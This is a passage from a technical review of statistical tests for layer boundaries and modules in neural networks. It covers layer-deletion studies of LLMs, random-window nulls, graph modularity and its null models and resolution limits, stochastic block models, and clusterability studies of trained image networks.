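Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. The main exception was the first layer, where either change was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers of Pythia models was also very harmful. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported that deleting any layer but the first barely affected a transformer's predictions.

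From these results and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The model first combines tokens into words and names, then builds up features, then turns these into predictions, and finally sharpens the predictions. The interventions support only part of this scheme, since they separate the ends of the network from the middle. The boundaries between the stages rest mainly on correlational evidence:

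- Early layers pay more attention to the previous five tokens.
- Neurons that make particular tokens more likely become common around the midpoint, and neurons that make tokens less likely are most common near the end.
- The logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, shows little progress towards the final prediction in the first half.

All of these could change gradually with depth. Lad and colleagues don't compare the boundaries with a null model, though they call them fuzzy and say that stages can overlap. If the middle had a sharp boundary, we'd expect swapping the layers on either side of it to be unusually harmful, but the middle layers were robust to such swaps throughout, which fits gradual change better.

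*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives stronger evidence for a change halfway. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio of the length of each layer's output to the length of the residual stream it is added to drops sharply near the middle. Some decline is expected even without training. If all layers add vectors of equal length in random directions, the stream's length after l layers is proportional to √l, so the ratio falls to a half by layer 4 and a quarter by layer 16. But that decline is smooth and steepest at the start, so it can't explain a sharp drop in the middle.

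They also skipped one layer at a time while the model read the early part of a text and measured the effect on the computations for later tokens. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed those computations considerably, but for most layers in the second half the effect was small. The late layers were still important for predicting the token that came immediately next. The two halves of the model therefore seem to have different functions.

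Part of this difference comes from the architecture. A layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so the effect must fall to zero by the last layer of any transformer. This doesn't explain why it falls so early. Most of these experiments used only ten maths problems, and the researchers located the change by inspecting the plots, so the evidence that the two halves differ is stronger than the evidence for a precise boundary between them.

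Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the layers of a smaller Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. But this evidence only measures similarity, and two models whose representations change smoothly from similar inputs to similar outputs would probably show the same pattern, whatever they compute in between.

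### Is the chosen layer better than a random one?

A random-window null tests whether a chosen group of layers is special by comparing it with random groups of the same width. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) applies it to "handoff layers", which supposedly mark the end of a concept's formation. For concepts such as sarcasm and urgency, Henry compared sentences that express the concept with similar sentences that don't. The difference between their average activations gives a direction at each layer. A score for how well the two sets of sentences separate rises and falls with depth, which divides the network into zones. The handoff layer is the layer just after a zone.

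Henry removed the concept's direction at the handoff layer and measured how much this reduced the separation. For the null, Henry repeated the test at 30 or 50 random windows, using the direction found at each. The chosen layers beat the null in 169 of 221 combinations of model and concept (76%). Three of the thirteen models failed, GPT-2 and the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, each beating the null for only 6 of 17 concepts.

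Beating the null in this count is a low standard. Even in the most successful model, only 8 of 17 concepts reached p < 0.05. Concepts in the same model also give related results, so the 221 combinations aren't independent tests (pseudoreplication).

Random windows also differ from handoff layers in depth. Removing a direction late in the network leaves fewer layers to rebuild it, which gives late layers an advantage. In a separate experiment on 29 models, Henry compared handoff layers with the same number of other layers at similar depths. The handoff layers outperformed them in 263 of 493 cases (53%), which is no better than chance. An earlier version, which used a single, usually shallower control layer, gave 94.5%. Depth therefore probably explains much of the success against random windows, and a better null would draw its windows from similar depths.

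### A fair test for a block boundary

The null hypothesis should be that the network changes smoothly with depth, perhaps faster in some places than in others. Fourier surrogates are a poor fit because a few dozen layers leave so few phases to randomise. Untrained networks are useful for showing what the architecture produces by itself, but a trained network could differ from them without having any boundary. A more direct test simulates smooth drift. For a matrix of cosine similarities between layers, it could work as follows:

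1. Fix the inputs and the range of possible boundaries in advance, and leave out dominant inputs or tokens.
2. For each possible boundary, compare pairs of layers the same distance apart. Subtract the average similarity of pairs that cross the boundary from that of pairs that don't, and average the result over distances. The test statistic is the largest value over all possible boundaries.
3. Measure the size of each layer's update and its angle to the residual stream, and fit smooth curves to both across depth.
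4. Build each surrogate from the real starting vectors by adding updates in otherwise random directions, with sizes and angles drawn from around the curves.
5. Compute the full similarity matrix for every surrogate and search all the possible boundaries again. If an algorithm also chose the number of blocks, it must choose again for each surrogate.

In the 12-layer example, the statistic is zero at every cut because similarity depends only on distance. In step 4, each layer's random deviation from the curve should be the same for all tokens, or it will average out and make the null distribution too narrow. The deviations should also be new draws from a fitted distribution. Shuffling the real ones would put the largest jump in every surrogate, and the test could then hardly ever detect a boundary that consists of one large jump. The result still depends on how flexible the curves are, so it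 should be reported for several levels of flexibility.

If a boundary passes, the next step is to test whether swapping the two layers on either side of it does more damage than swapping other neighbouring layers at similar depths. The similarity analysis has to fix the boundary's position beforehand, so that the swap experiment doesn't search for it. A model with 32 layers has 31 such swaps, so even if the predicted one is the most harmful, p is 1/31, about 0.03. With 12 layers, p can't go below 1/11, about 0.09, and a convincing result would need several separately trained models with the boundary at the same depth.

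## What does modularity measure, and when does it mislead?

A module is a group of individual units that can come from several layers, whereas a block consists of whole layers. To find modules, researchers often treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges, and search for the division into groups with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of edges that fall inside the groups minus the share expected in a random graph, so it has a null model built in. This random graph is usually the wrong one for neural networks, and even for ordinary graphs a high score is weak evidence of modules.

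### The configuration model

A node's degree is its number of edges. Degrees constrain many other properties of a graph, so a null model that changed them could make almost any real graph look unusual. The configuration model keeps every node's degree and randomises everything else. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces comparisons with null models back to the 1930s. The sociologists Moreno and Jennings asked 26 girls at a New York training school to name three preferred dining partners each, then compared the answers with seven networks in which every girl's three choices were random.

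Stub matching builds a random graph from scratch:

1. Give each node as many half-edges, or stubs, as its degree.
2. Join two stubs picked at random, and repeat until none are left.

The graph may then contain loops (edges from a node to itself) or several edges between the same two nodes. For example, four nodes with degrees 2, 2, 1 and 1 have six stubs, which can pair up in 15 ways. Only eight of these pairings give a simple graph, one without loops or multiple edges. When loops and multiple edges are allowed, results can also depend on whether we count pairings or distinct graphs. Here, eight of the 15 pairings produce a connected graph, but only two of the six distinct graphs are connected. Fosdick and colleagues show that this choice can change a study's conclusions, though it makes no difference if all the graphs are simple.

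Edge swaps start from the real graph and keep it simple throughout:

1. Pick two edges at random, say u–v and x–y.
2. Replace them with u–y and x–v, which leaves all four degrees unchanged.
3. If this would create a loop or a double edge, keep the current graph and count it again.
4. Repeat many times.

*Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) includes the recount in step 3 because ignoring failed swaps and trying again would oversample graphs that allow many swaps.

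### The score

Newman and Girvan introduced modularity in 2004. For a graph with L edges, it is

Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here l is the number of edges inside a group and d is the total degree of its nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share expected there under the configuration model. A graph with L edges has 2L stubs, of which d belong to the group, so the probability that a random edge has both ends in the group is about (d/2L)². Putting all the nodes in one group gives Q = 0, and no partition can reach 1.

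Take two triangles joined by one edge. The graph has seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside it and a total degree of 7, which consists of the six ends of its own edges and one end of the joining edge. Therefore

Q = 2 × [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ] = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.357

About 86% of the edges lie inside the groups, against the 50% expected by chance.

The same reasoning gives an expected k_i k_j / 2L edges between two nodes with degrees k_i and k_j. *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* (2026) points out that this works only for sparse graphs, in which no node's degree exceeds the square root of the number of nodes. In a graph with 10,000 edges, two nodes of degree 300 would have 4.5 expected edges between them, but a simple graph allows at most one.

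### Layered networks need a different null

A network with eight layers of w units, where each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, has 7w² edges. It has no modules, because each unit connects equally to all units in the next layer. Cutting the network between the fourth and fifth layers leaves 3w² edges inside each half and w² edges across the cut. These are the same proportions as in the two triangles, so Q is again 6/7 − 1/2, or 0.357. Dividing the layers into groups of three, two and three gives an even higher score, 0.378.

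The ordinary configuration model lets any node connect to any other. In this example, only about 24% of its expected edges run between neighbouring layers. The other 76% lie within a layer or skip over one, and the architecture has no such edges. Any run of neighbouring layers therefore contains more edges than the null model predicts.

The score also depends on depth. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) calculates that a simple chain of S nodes has a maximum modularity, Q, of about 1 − 2/√S. A deep, fully connected network is a chain of layers, so 100 layers give a maximum Q of about 0.8 whatever their width. With only two or three layers, the network is a complete bipartite graph, in which the nodes form two classes and every node connects to all those in the other class. Such a graph has a maximum Q of 0. We therefore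 learn little about modules by comparing Q between networks of different depths.

Accounting for edge direction doesn't solve this. Directed modularity counts each node's outgoing and incoming edges separately, but it still allows an edge from any layer to any other, and the two halves score 0.367.

A better null allows only the edges that the architecture allows. Santo Fortunato's review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes Barber's version for bipartite graphs, in which the expected number of edges within a class is zero. This extends naturally to deeper networks by treating each pair of neighbouring layers separately. For unit i in layer a and unit j in layer a + 1, the expected number of edges is

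P_ij = (edges from i to layer a + 1) × (edges from layer a to j) / (all edges between the two layers)

P_ij is zero for all other pairs. In the fully connected example, P_ij = w × w / w² = 1 for each allowed pair, which equals the actual number of edges between them, so every partition scores 0. A transformer needs a longer list of allowed pairs, because its residual stream lets each component read the output of all earlier ones.

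The analyst draws surrogates from this null by swapping only edges that connect the same two layers. A fully connected layer allows no swaps because every possible edge already exists. Its wiring can't contain modules, so any claim about modules has to rest on the weights.

Weighted modularity replaces the number of edges with the sum of their weights, and each node's degree with its strength, the total weight of its edges. Shuffling the weights between two layers keeps the set of weights but not the strengths, so if a few units have unusually large weights, the shuffle spreads those weights across other units. Simulated annealing, described above for time series, could find shuffles that also keep the strengths nearly unchanged. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the weighted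 modularity, so the weights need to be put on a common scale before the analysis.

When a network has negative edges, network scientists usually compute modularity separately for the positive and negative edges and subtract the negative score from the positive one, often scaling each by its relative importance. This favours groups with positive edges inside them and negative edges between them, which makes sense for people who like or dislike one another. But in a neural network, a large negative weight is a strong influence, and a unit may well belong to the same mechanism as the unit it suppresses. Absolute weights are therefore better suited to claims about which units affect one another, and signed weights to claims about which units tend to be active together. In either case, shuffling positive and negative weights separately preserves each connection's sign.

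### Random graphs score high

The term (d/2L)² is the share of edges expected to fall inside a group chosen in advance. Maximising Q, however, means choosing the groups after seeing the edges, and there are so many possible partitions that even a random graph has some that score well.

Guimerà and colleagues give the example of a random graph with 200 nodes, in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge. Such a graph has about 400 edges, four per node on average counting both ends. Its best partition typically has seven groups with about 36 edges inside each, when random groups of that size would have about eight. Roughly 250 of the 400 edges therefore lie inside groups, although the graph has no built-in structure. For S nodes and edge probability p, they proposed an approximate formula for the maximum:

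Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) · (2/pS)^(2/3)

This gives 0.54 for the example. Two years later, Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, used results from the physics of disordered magnets to derive a different formula:

Q ≈ 0.97 · √((1 − p)/(pS))

The formula gives 0.48 for the same graph. Since pS is close to the average degree, it predicts a Q of about 0.24 for a large random graph with an average degree of 16, and about 0.10 for one with an average degree of 100.

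Mathematicians have since proved that the square root is right, and *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews the results. As random graphs grow, their maximum modularity is almost certain to be on the order of 1/√(average degree), unless they are extremely sparse or nearly complete, and it stays below 3.06/√(average degree). If the average degree is at most about 1, the maximum approaches 1. In large random graphs where every node has exactly three edges, it lies between 0.667 and 0.790. People often treat values above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules, but these three-edge random graphs score about twice that.

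Guimerà and colleagues attributed the high scores to chance fluctuations in where the edges fall. Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman (2023), in *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs*, proved that fluctuations aren't necessary. Any large, fairly sparse graph whose degrees are not too uneven has a modularity of at least a constant divided by the square root of its average degree, however its edges are arranged. Complete bipartite graphs can fall below the bound because a few nodes may hold half the total degree.

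Researchers prune a neural network by removing its smallest weights, and having fewer edges can by itself raise the network's maximum modularity, Q. For example, removing 99% of the edges from a random graph might reduce its average degree from 1,000 to 10. By Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, this raises the maximum Q from 0.03 to 0.31. A pruned network therefore needs surrogates with the same number of edges.

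McDiarmid and Skerman warn against using random partitions of the real graph as the null. Random partitions have negative modularity on average, so almost any partition found by a search will score higher. The null has to come from running the same search on random graphs.

### False positives and false negatives

*Community detection in networks* (2016) points out that Q subtracts the null model's average but does not account for its spread. The usual remedy is to rewire the graph many times, find the maximum Q of each rewired version, and calculate a z-score for the real graph's maximum. Researchers often treat a z-score above 2 or 3 as significant. According to Fortunato's review, however, some graphs with no convincing groups have high z-scores, and some with widely accepted groups have low ones.

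The eight-layer network shows how a false positive can arise. It has 100 units per layer, so 800 nodes, and 70,000 edges. A random graph of that size has a maximum Q of about 0.06, while the layered network's maximum is at least 0.378. Its z-score against ordinary rewired graphs would be very large, but only because rewiring destroys the layers.

Small differences in Q also produce large z-scores in large graphs. McDiarmid and Skerman show that removing one edge from a graph with L edges changes its maximum Q by less than 2/L. When L is large, the surrogates' values therefore vary very little, and a difference of no practical importance can be many standard deviations.

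A modularity search can miss real groups because accidental ones can score higher. Reichardt and Bornholdt considered graphs of 128 nodes in four equal groups, with an average degree of 16. By chance, about four of a node's edges would stay inside its group. If seven do, the groups are real, but their modularity is only 7/16 − 1/4, or 0.19. A random graph with the same average degree can be divided into groups with a modularity of about 0.23. The search may therefore return accidental groups instead of the real ones, with a score no higher than a random graph's.

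Modularity can also miss a single small module, because Q sums over the whole graph. A group containing 50 of a graph's 32,491 edges can add at most 0.0015 to Q, even if nothing else connects to it. A test of one proposed module should use the number of edges inside that group as its statistic.

A network can have a high Q and still have a negative z-score. *Fast and accurate determination of modularity and its effect size* (2014) reports a very high Q for a network of people who vouch for one another's encryption keys, but the network was much less modular than random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges. Those random graphs didn't preserve each node's degree, so uneven degrees could be part of the explanation.

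*Robustness of community structure in networks* (2007) considers such failures rare and accepts a high z-score as supporting evidence, though not as proof. It proposes testing instead whether the groups survive small changes, such as adding or deleting a few edges. This helps detect groups that depend on accidents of the data, but it wouldn't reveal the error in the eight-layer example, because deleting a few edges would hardly affect the best division into runs of layers.

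Since the surrogates' maxima don't follow a normal distribution, the rank-based Monte Carlo p-value is safer than one calculated from z. Each surrogate also needs as many search restarts as the real graph, because a more thorough search finds higher modularity values.

### The resolution limit

Even when a graph has obvious modules, the partition with the highest Q may not be the one that separates them. Suppose we merge groups A and B, which have l_AB edges between them. Those edges now count as internal, but the expected share also increases. The net change is

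ΔQ = l_AB/L − d_A d_B/(2L²)

Merging therefore raises Q whenever l_AB is greater than d_A d_B/2L, the number of edges the configuration model predicts between the two groups. In a large graph, this number falls below one for small groups, so a single edge between them is enough for merging to raise Q.

*Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) illustrated this with a ring of n cliques, groups in which every node connects to every other. Each clique has m nodes, and a single edge joins it to each of its two neighbours.

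1. A clique has m(m − 1)/2 internal edges and one end of each of two joining edges, so its total degree is d = m(m − 1) + 2.
2. The whole ring has a total degree of 2L = nd.
3. The configuration model predicts d²/2L = d/n edges between two cliques.
4. Neighbouring cliques have one edge between them, so merging them raises Q once n > m(m − 1) + 2.

For a ring of five-node cliques, the threshold is 22 cliques. With 30 cliques, the true groups have a Q of 0.876, and merging them in neighbouring pairs raises it to 0.888. Whether two cliques merge therefore depends on how many others are in the graph, even if the cliques themselves are unchanged.

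The same calculation applies to any two groups that have l internal edges each, one edge between them and one edge each to the rest of the graph. Merging them raises Q if l is below about √(L/2). Circuit researchers often represent GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2, as a graph with 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLP layers, input and output. In an unweighted graph of that size, √(L/2) is about 127 edges. Merging two such groups would raise Q if they were 16-node cliques, with 120 internal edges each, but lower it if they were 17-node cliques, with 136 each. An unweighted analysis of the real GPT-2 graph would not be useful, because every untrained copy has the same edges.

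Groups with more connections to the outside can merge even when they are much larger, in the extreme case when each contains up to a quarter of all the edges. One wrong edge may also merge two groups. McDiarmid and Skerman point out that this makes the best partition fragile, even though the maximum value of Q barely changes.

Fortunato and Barthélemy maximised modularity in five real networks, then maximised it again inside each module to look for hidden groups. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons and 2,345 connections, the best partition had four modules and a modularity (Q) of 0.402. The second search divided these into 15 smaller modules, which lowered Q to 0.361. They call the procedure useful but unsafe, because it ignores the edges between the original modules. They also didn't compare the smaller modules with random graphs, which would split into groups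 too, so some of the 15 may be due to chance.

*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) traces the resolution limit to the null model's assumption about edges between groups. Good and colleagues took the ring of cliques and spread the weight of each clique's two joining edges evenly over links to all the other cliques. The limit disappeared because the weight between any two cliques then shrank as the graph grew, as the null model predicts. A dense network with many small weights may therefore avoid the problem, while a pruned one is more exposed to it.

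### Why a resolution parameter doesn't cure it

A common response is to multiply the null term by a number λ:

Q_λ = sum over groups of [ l/L − λ(d/2L)² ]

Ordinary modularity sets the resolution parameter λ to 1, and higher values favour smaller groups. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that a value high enough to separate small groups can also break up large ones.

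Their example has two identical cliques and one large group whose internal edges are random, with a single edge between each pair of groups. Two conditions must hold to recover these three groups:

- λ must be greater than 2L/d², where d is the total degree of one clique. Otherwise the cliques merge.
- λ must be less than 2αL/M, where M is the number of edges inside the random group. Otherwise that group splits in two.

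The number α is the share of the random group's edges that cross its best division into halves. An arbitrary division would cut half the edges, but the best one cuts fewer. For an average degree of 100, α is about 0.42. Both limits are proportional to L, so the size of the whole graph doesn't affect whether they conflict. With cliques of 13 nodes and a random group with an average degree of 100, they conflict once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, and then no value of λ in the ordinary range works. A very high λ could split the random group into single nodes while leaving the cliques whole, but this also fails if the random group has enough nodes of low degree.

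Real networks often have modules of very different sizes, so this difficulty arises in practice. Tuning λ is also part of the search, so each surrogate needs the same tuning. *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* tries a different remedy, normalising each group's score separately. It attributes modularity's bias towards equal-sized groups to the lack of this normalisation.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

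Suppose a graph has k equally large groups with few edges between them. According to Good and colleagues, merging two of these groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the groups form a chain, each of the k − 1 boundaries between neighbours can be kept or removed, which gives 2^(k−1) partitions, or 524,288 for 20 groups. More links between groups allow even more partitions. Merging many groups at once lowers Q further, but a great many of these partitions still have scores close to the maximum.

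Search algorithms therefore find a high Q easily, but repeated runs may return different modules. Good and colleagues studied three metabolic networks, whose edges represent chemical reactions in cells. Partitions with nearly equal Q differed in module sizes and in which nodes belonged to the largest modules, though they shared some other properties.

Such disagreement can easily be mistaken for a difference between networks. If two networks trained from different seeds seem to have different modules, the algorithm may have picked different near-optimal partitions. Before comparing seeds, a researcher should run the search many times on a single network and record how often each pair of units ends up in the same group. Pairs that nearly always stay together are a better basis for a claim than any single partition.

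### Fitting a model of the groups

A stochastic block model (SBM) describes how groups could produce the graph. Each node belongs to one of k groups, and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The degree-corrected version also gives each node its own factor, which raises or lowers the probability of its edges. Without that factor, the model tends to sort nodes by degree. The nodes in an SBM group don't have to be densely connected to each other, as long as they share a pattern of connections to other groups.

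More groups always allow a closer fit, so there has to be a penalty for adding them. One option is to choose the model with the shortest description length:

description length = bits to describe the groups and their edge counts + bits to describe the graph once these are known

The two triangles show how this works. Without groups, seven edges can occupy the 15 possible pairs of nodes in 6,435 ways, so it takes log₂ 6,435, or 12.7 bits, to specify which pairs have edges. With two groups, the description has three parts:

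1. Six nodes can form at most two groups in 32 ways, which takes 5 bits.
2. For two groups of three nodes, the numbers of edges inside and between them have 16 possible combinations, which takes 4 bits.
3. Both triangles are complete, so the only remaining question is which of nine pairs has the joining edge. That takes 3.2 bits.

The total is 12.2 bits, a reduction of only half a bit. Six nodes are too few to provide real evidence for groups. For two cliques of ten nodes joined by one edge, dividing the nodes into two groups reduces the description from about 186 bits to about 37. Modularity distinguishes these cases poorly, since Q rises only from 0.357 to 0.489.

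The network scientist Tiago Peixoto developed much of this approach. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* gives an example using a graph generated from an SBM with 30 groups. Maximising modularity found 18 of them, while fitting an SBM found all 30. This test favours the SBM because the graph came from the model being fitted.

Real networks provide a fairer comparison. *Hidden models and latent compression in community detection* reports results for more than 500 of them. On some of them, Infomap, a popular method that groups nodes among which a random walk tends to linger, gave worse compression than a plain random graph model with no groups.

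Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset (2018), in *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, tested 16 methods on 572 real networks. They hid some of each network's edges, found groups using the rest, and scored each method by how well its groups predicted the hidden edges rather than by compression. Some methods found ten times as many groups as others in the same data. SBMs chosen by description length did best overall, but no method was best on every network. Ghasemian and colleagues ignored edge weights and directions, so the ranking may not carry over to neural networks.

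Block models also assume that edges within a group are independent once the groups and degrees are known. If connection strength changes smoothly across units, a block model may split the gradient into several groups, much as a hidden Markov model splits smooth drift in training into states. The penalty for extra groups limits how many the model can find. In a sparse graph, this maximum grows roughly with the square root of the number of nodes, similar to the limit for modularity.

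An SBM would also describe the fully connected eight-layer network with eight groups, one for each layer. This description is accurate and very short, but it only recovers the architecture. For a claim about modules, the baseline model should already include the layers, so that additional groups count as evidence of modules only if they shorten the description further. Even then, the shortest description is only the best among the models compared, and a model with smooth gradients and no groups might do better.

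## Do trained networks contain modules?

In a trained network, "module" can mean a group of units that connect mostly with one another, which is the sense used so far, or a group of units that carries out one subtask. Researchers often look for the first kind in the hope of finding the second, because weights are easier to read than functions.

Structural and functional modularity do not imply each other. A weak connection can carry the one signal that another group depends on, and a strong connection does nothing if the unit it comes from is never active. In a plain layered network, units in the same layer have no connections to each other, even if they do identical work. Subtasks may also need to share information. For example, *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) notes that knowing what an object is helps to locate it. It also cites Béna and Goodman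 (2021), who found that extremely sparse connections between modules did not always keep their functions separate.

### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for modules in the wiring of image-recognition networks, using only the weights. The paper replaced *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which called the same property modularity. "Clusterability" is the more careful term because it doesn't imply anything about function.

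They treated each unit as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes were channels (sets of units that share a filter). They scored a division into k groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of connections leaving the group / total strength of the group's units)

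Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. If all the groups have the same total strength, modularity is Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k, so a lower n-cut means a higher modularity.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally hard, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering:

1. Build a matrix A of connection strengths and a diagonal matrix D of the units' total strengths.
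2. Find the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each unit k coordinates, and strongly connected units tend to get similar ones.
3. Group units with similar coordinates, using the standard k-means algorithm.
4. Calculate the n-cut of the result.

They mostly used 12 groups. For the null, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and repeated the whole procedure on every shuffle. A network that scores better than all 50 has a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02. They used 100 shuffles for the large networks trained on ImageNet.

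They measured each of the smaller networks before and after pruning removed 90% of its weights. Some networks were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, or with an L1 or L2 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero.

| Networks | Measurements that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|
| Small fully connected, no penalty (with or without dropout) | 40 of 40 |
| Small fully connected, L1 or L2 penalty | 7 of 40 |
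| Small convolutional | 13 of 80 |
| Medium convolutional (CIFAR-10) | 10 of 50 |
| Large convolutional (ImageNet) | 5 of 6 |

In total, 75 of 216 measurements (35%) beat every shuffle, compared with about four expected by chance. The sixth ImageNet network beat 99 of its 100 shuffles. But the result depends heavily on how the network was trained. None of the small convolutional networks passed after pruning, and nine of the ten passes on CIFAR-10 came from pruned networks trained with dropout.

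The effects are also smaller than one might expect from the p-values. This table shows the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. For 12 equal groups chosen at random, that share would be about 92%.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, unpruned | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Digits, unpruned, dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| Digits, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Digits, pruned, dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
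| Digits, pruned, L1 penalty | 83.9% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |

ResNet-50 and the pruned digit networks with dropout are more clustered than their shuffled versions, but they are not close to separable. ResNet-50 differs from its shuffled versions by dozens of standard deviations, which amounts to only half a percentage point. The digit networks show a larger effect, though about 70% of the average group's connection strength still goes outside the group.

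### What the shuffles leave open

Because shuffling changes each unit's total strength, unequal units could produce a difference even if the network has no modules.

Suppose half the units in a hidden layer have incoming connections three times as strong as their outgoing ones, and the other half have the reverse. Grouping the first half with the layer below and the second half with the layer above cuts a quarter of the layer's connection strength. If incoming and outgoing strengths were equal, any such grouping would cut half. Shuffling evens out the strengths, so the real network would appear more modular than its shuffled versions. Rescaling ReLU units, as described in the previous section, can create this imbalance.

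Unequal strengths can also have the opposite effect. For example, a layer might have four inputs and four outputs, but only two of each are connected, by four equally strong connections. The best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1. If we scatter the same four connections at random over the 16 possible positions, the graph falls into separate pieces about two-thirds of the time, which gives an n-cut of 0. The real layer looks unusually hard to divide, but only because half its units are unused.

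Something similar probably explains why, with the L1 penalty, the shuffles were far more clusterable than the trained networks. An L1 penalty can remove nearly all of a unit's connections, and the shuffle spreads the surviving weights thinly over every unit. Filan and colleagues also found that some trained networks had an n-cut near zero because a few units were almost disconnected. They retrained those networks because they felt the score misrepresented the rest of the network. A fair comparison would also redraw shuffles that have a near-zero n-cut for the same reason.

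A stricter null would also preserve each unit's total incoming and outgoing strength, using simulated annealing as suggested in the previous section. In some pruned networks, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights, which preserves each unit's number of connections but not their total strength. The trained networks were still more clusterable than these shuffles. The shuffles were more clusterable than full shuffles, so pruning seems to leave wiring that is easier to divide. But neither null preserves the strengths, so differences in total strength between units remain a possible explanation for the results.

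The result also depends on the number of groups. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, 116 of 120 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles, but with two groups none of 40 did, probably because the algorithm separated early layers from late ones, like the cut through the eight-layer network in the previous section. The two-group n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33, close to the 0.34 that cutting these networks between the first and second hidden layers would give if all connections were equally strong. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the n-cut of such a division, so the test could hardly detect anything.

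Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and none of the 20 was more clusterable than its shuffles. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles, by about as much as networks trained on pictures of clothing. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning, and weight updates alone don't produce it. But random labels have no natural subtasks, so these clusters are unlikely to correspond to any.

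A task with two natural parts gave mixed results. Some networks were given two images side by side and had to add their class numbers, while others were given two images of the same class and had to name it. The adding networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffled versions in 20 of 20 measurements, and the others did in 13 of 20. But the adding networks' n-cut was not consistently lower than that of the other networks.

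### Do the clusters do separate jobs?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, directly tested the function of groups of units in image-recognition networks. They clustered the units by their weights or by correlations between their activations, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

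A group's importance is the drop in accuracy when it is switched off. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, clusters ranked near the top for importance more often than expected. But in 13 of the 20, the average cluster was less important than the average random group. Clustering therefore finds some unusually important groups among many unimportant ones. The random groups also don't match the clusters in connection strength, and a group of strongly connected units might matter more whether or not it forms a module.

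In all 20 combinations, switching off a cluster harmed the image classes more evenly, on average, than switching off a random group. If each cluster handled particular classes, switching one off would have harmed some classes much more than others.

Hod and colleagues found more support for specialisation in features of the input. They generated an image to excite each group of units as strongly as possible, and clusters usually responded more strongly than random groups. For clusters based on activations, this result is partly circular, because units with correlated activations are likely to respond to the same image. For clusters based on weights, average scores ranged from 0.87 to 1.10, where 1 means no difference from random groups.

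It is also unclear what it means for two units to have the same function. Lange and colleagues compared two families of measures of functional similarity in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, with 500 untrained networks for reference. Upstream measures treat two units as similar if they respond to inputs in similar ways, while downstream measures do so if changing either one has a similar effect on the output or the loss. For each measure, they grouped the units in a layer by maximising modularity.

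The groups mostly agreed within each family of measures, upstream or downstream, but had little in common across the two families. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, while the agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Anyone claiming that units share a function therefore has to specify whether they mean what drives the units or what the units affect.

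Dropout raised modularity more than any other training method Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower modularity by spreading functions over many units. They think dropout turns the units in a cluster into near-copies of one another, so that the network can cope when some are off. They suggest that this may also be why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. Backup copies form a tight cluster, but not what people usually mean by a module. Lange and colleagues also question whether modularity's null model suits similarity scores, since it was designed for random connections in a graph.

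*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) uses differentiable weight masks to look for functional modules. A mask switches off some of a trained network's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent finds which weights a given subtask needs. The network reuses a module if the same operation needs the same weights in different settings, and it specialises if different operations need different weights.

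Overlap between masks needs its own null model, because two random masks that each keep half the weights share, on average, half the weights they keep. Finding a mask that works is also weak evidence that training created a module, since Wortsman and colleagues (2020) found subnetworks that performed well inside a network with fixed random weights.

### Forcing networks to be modular

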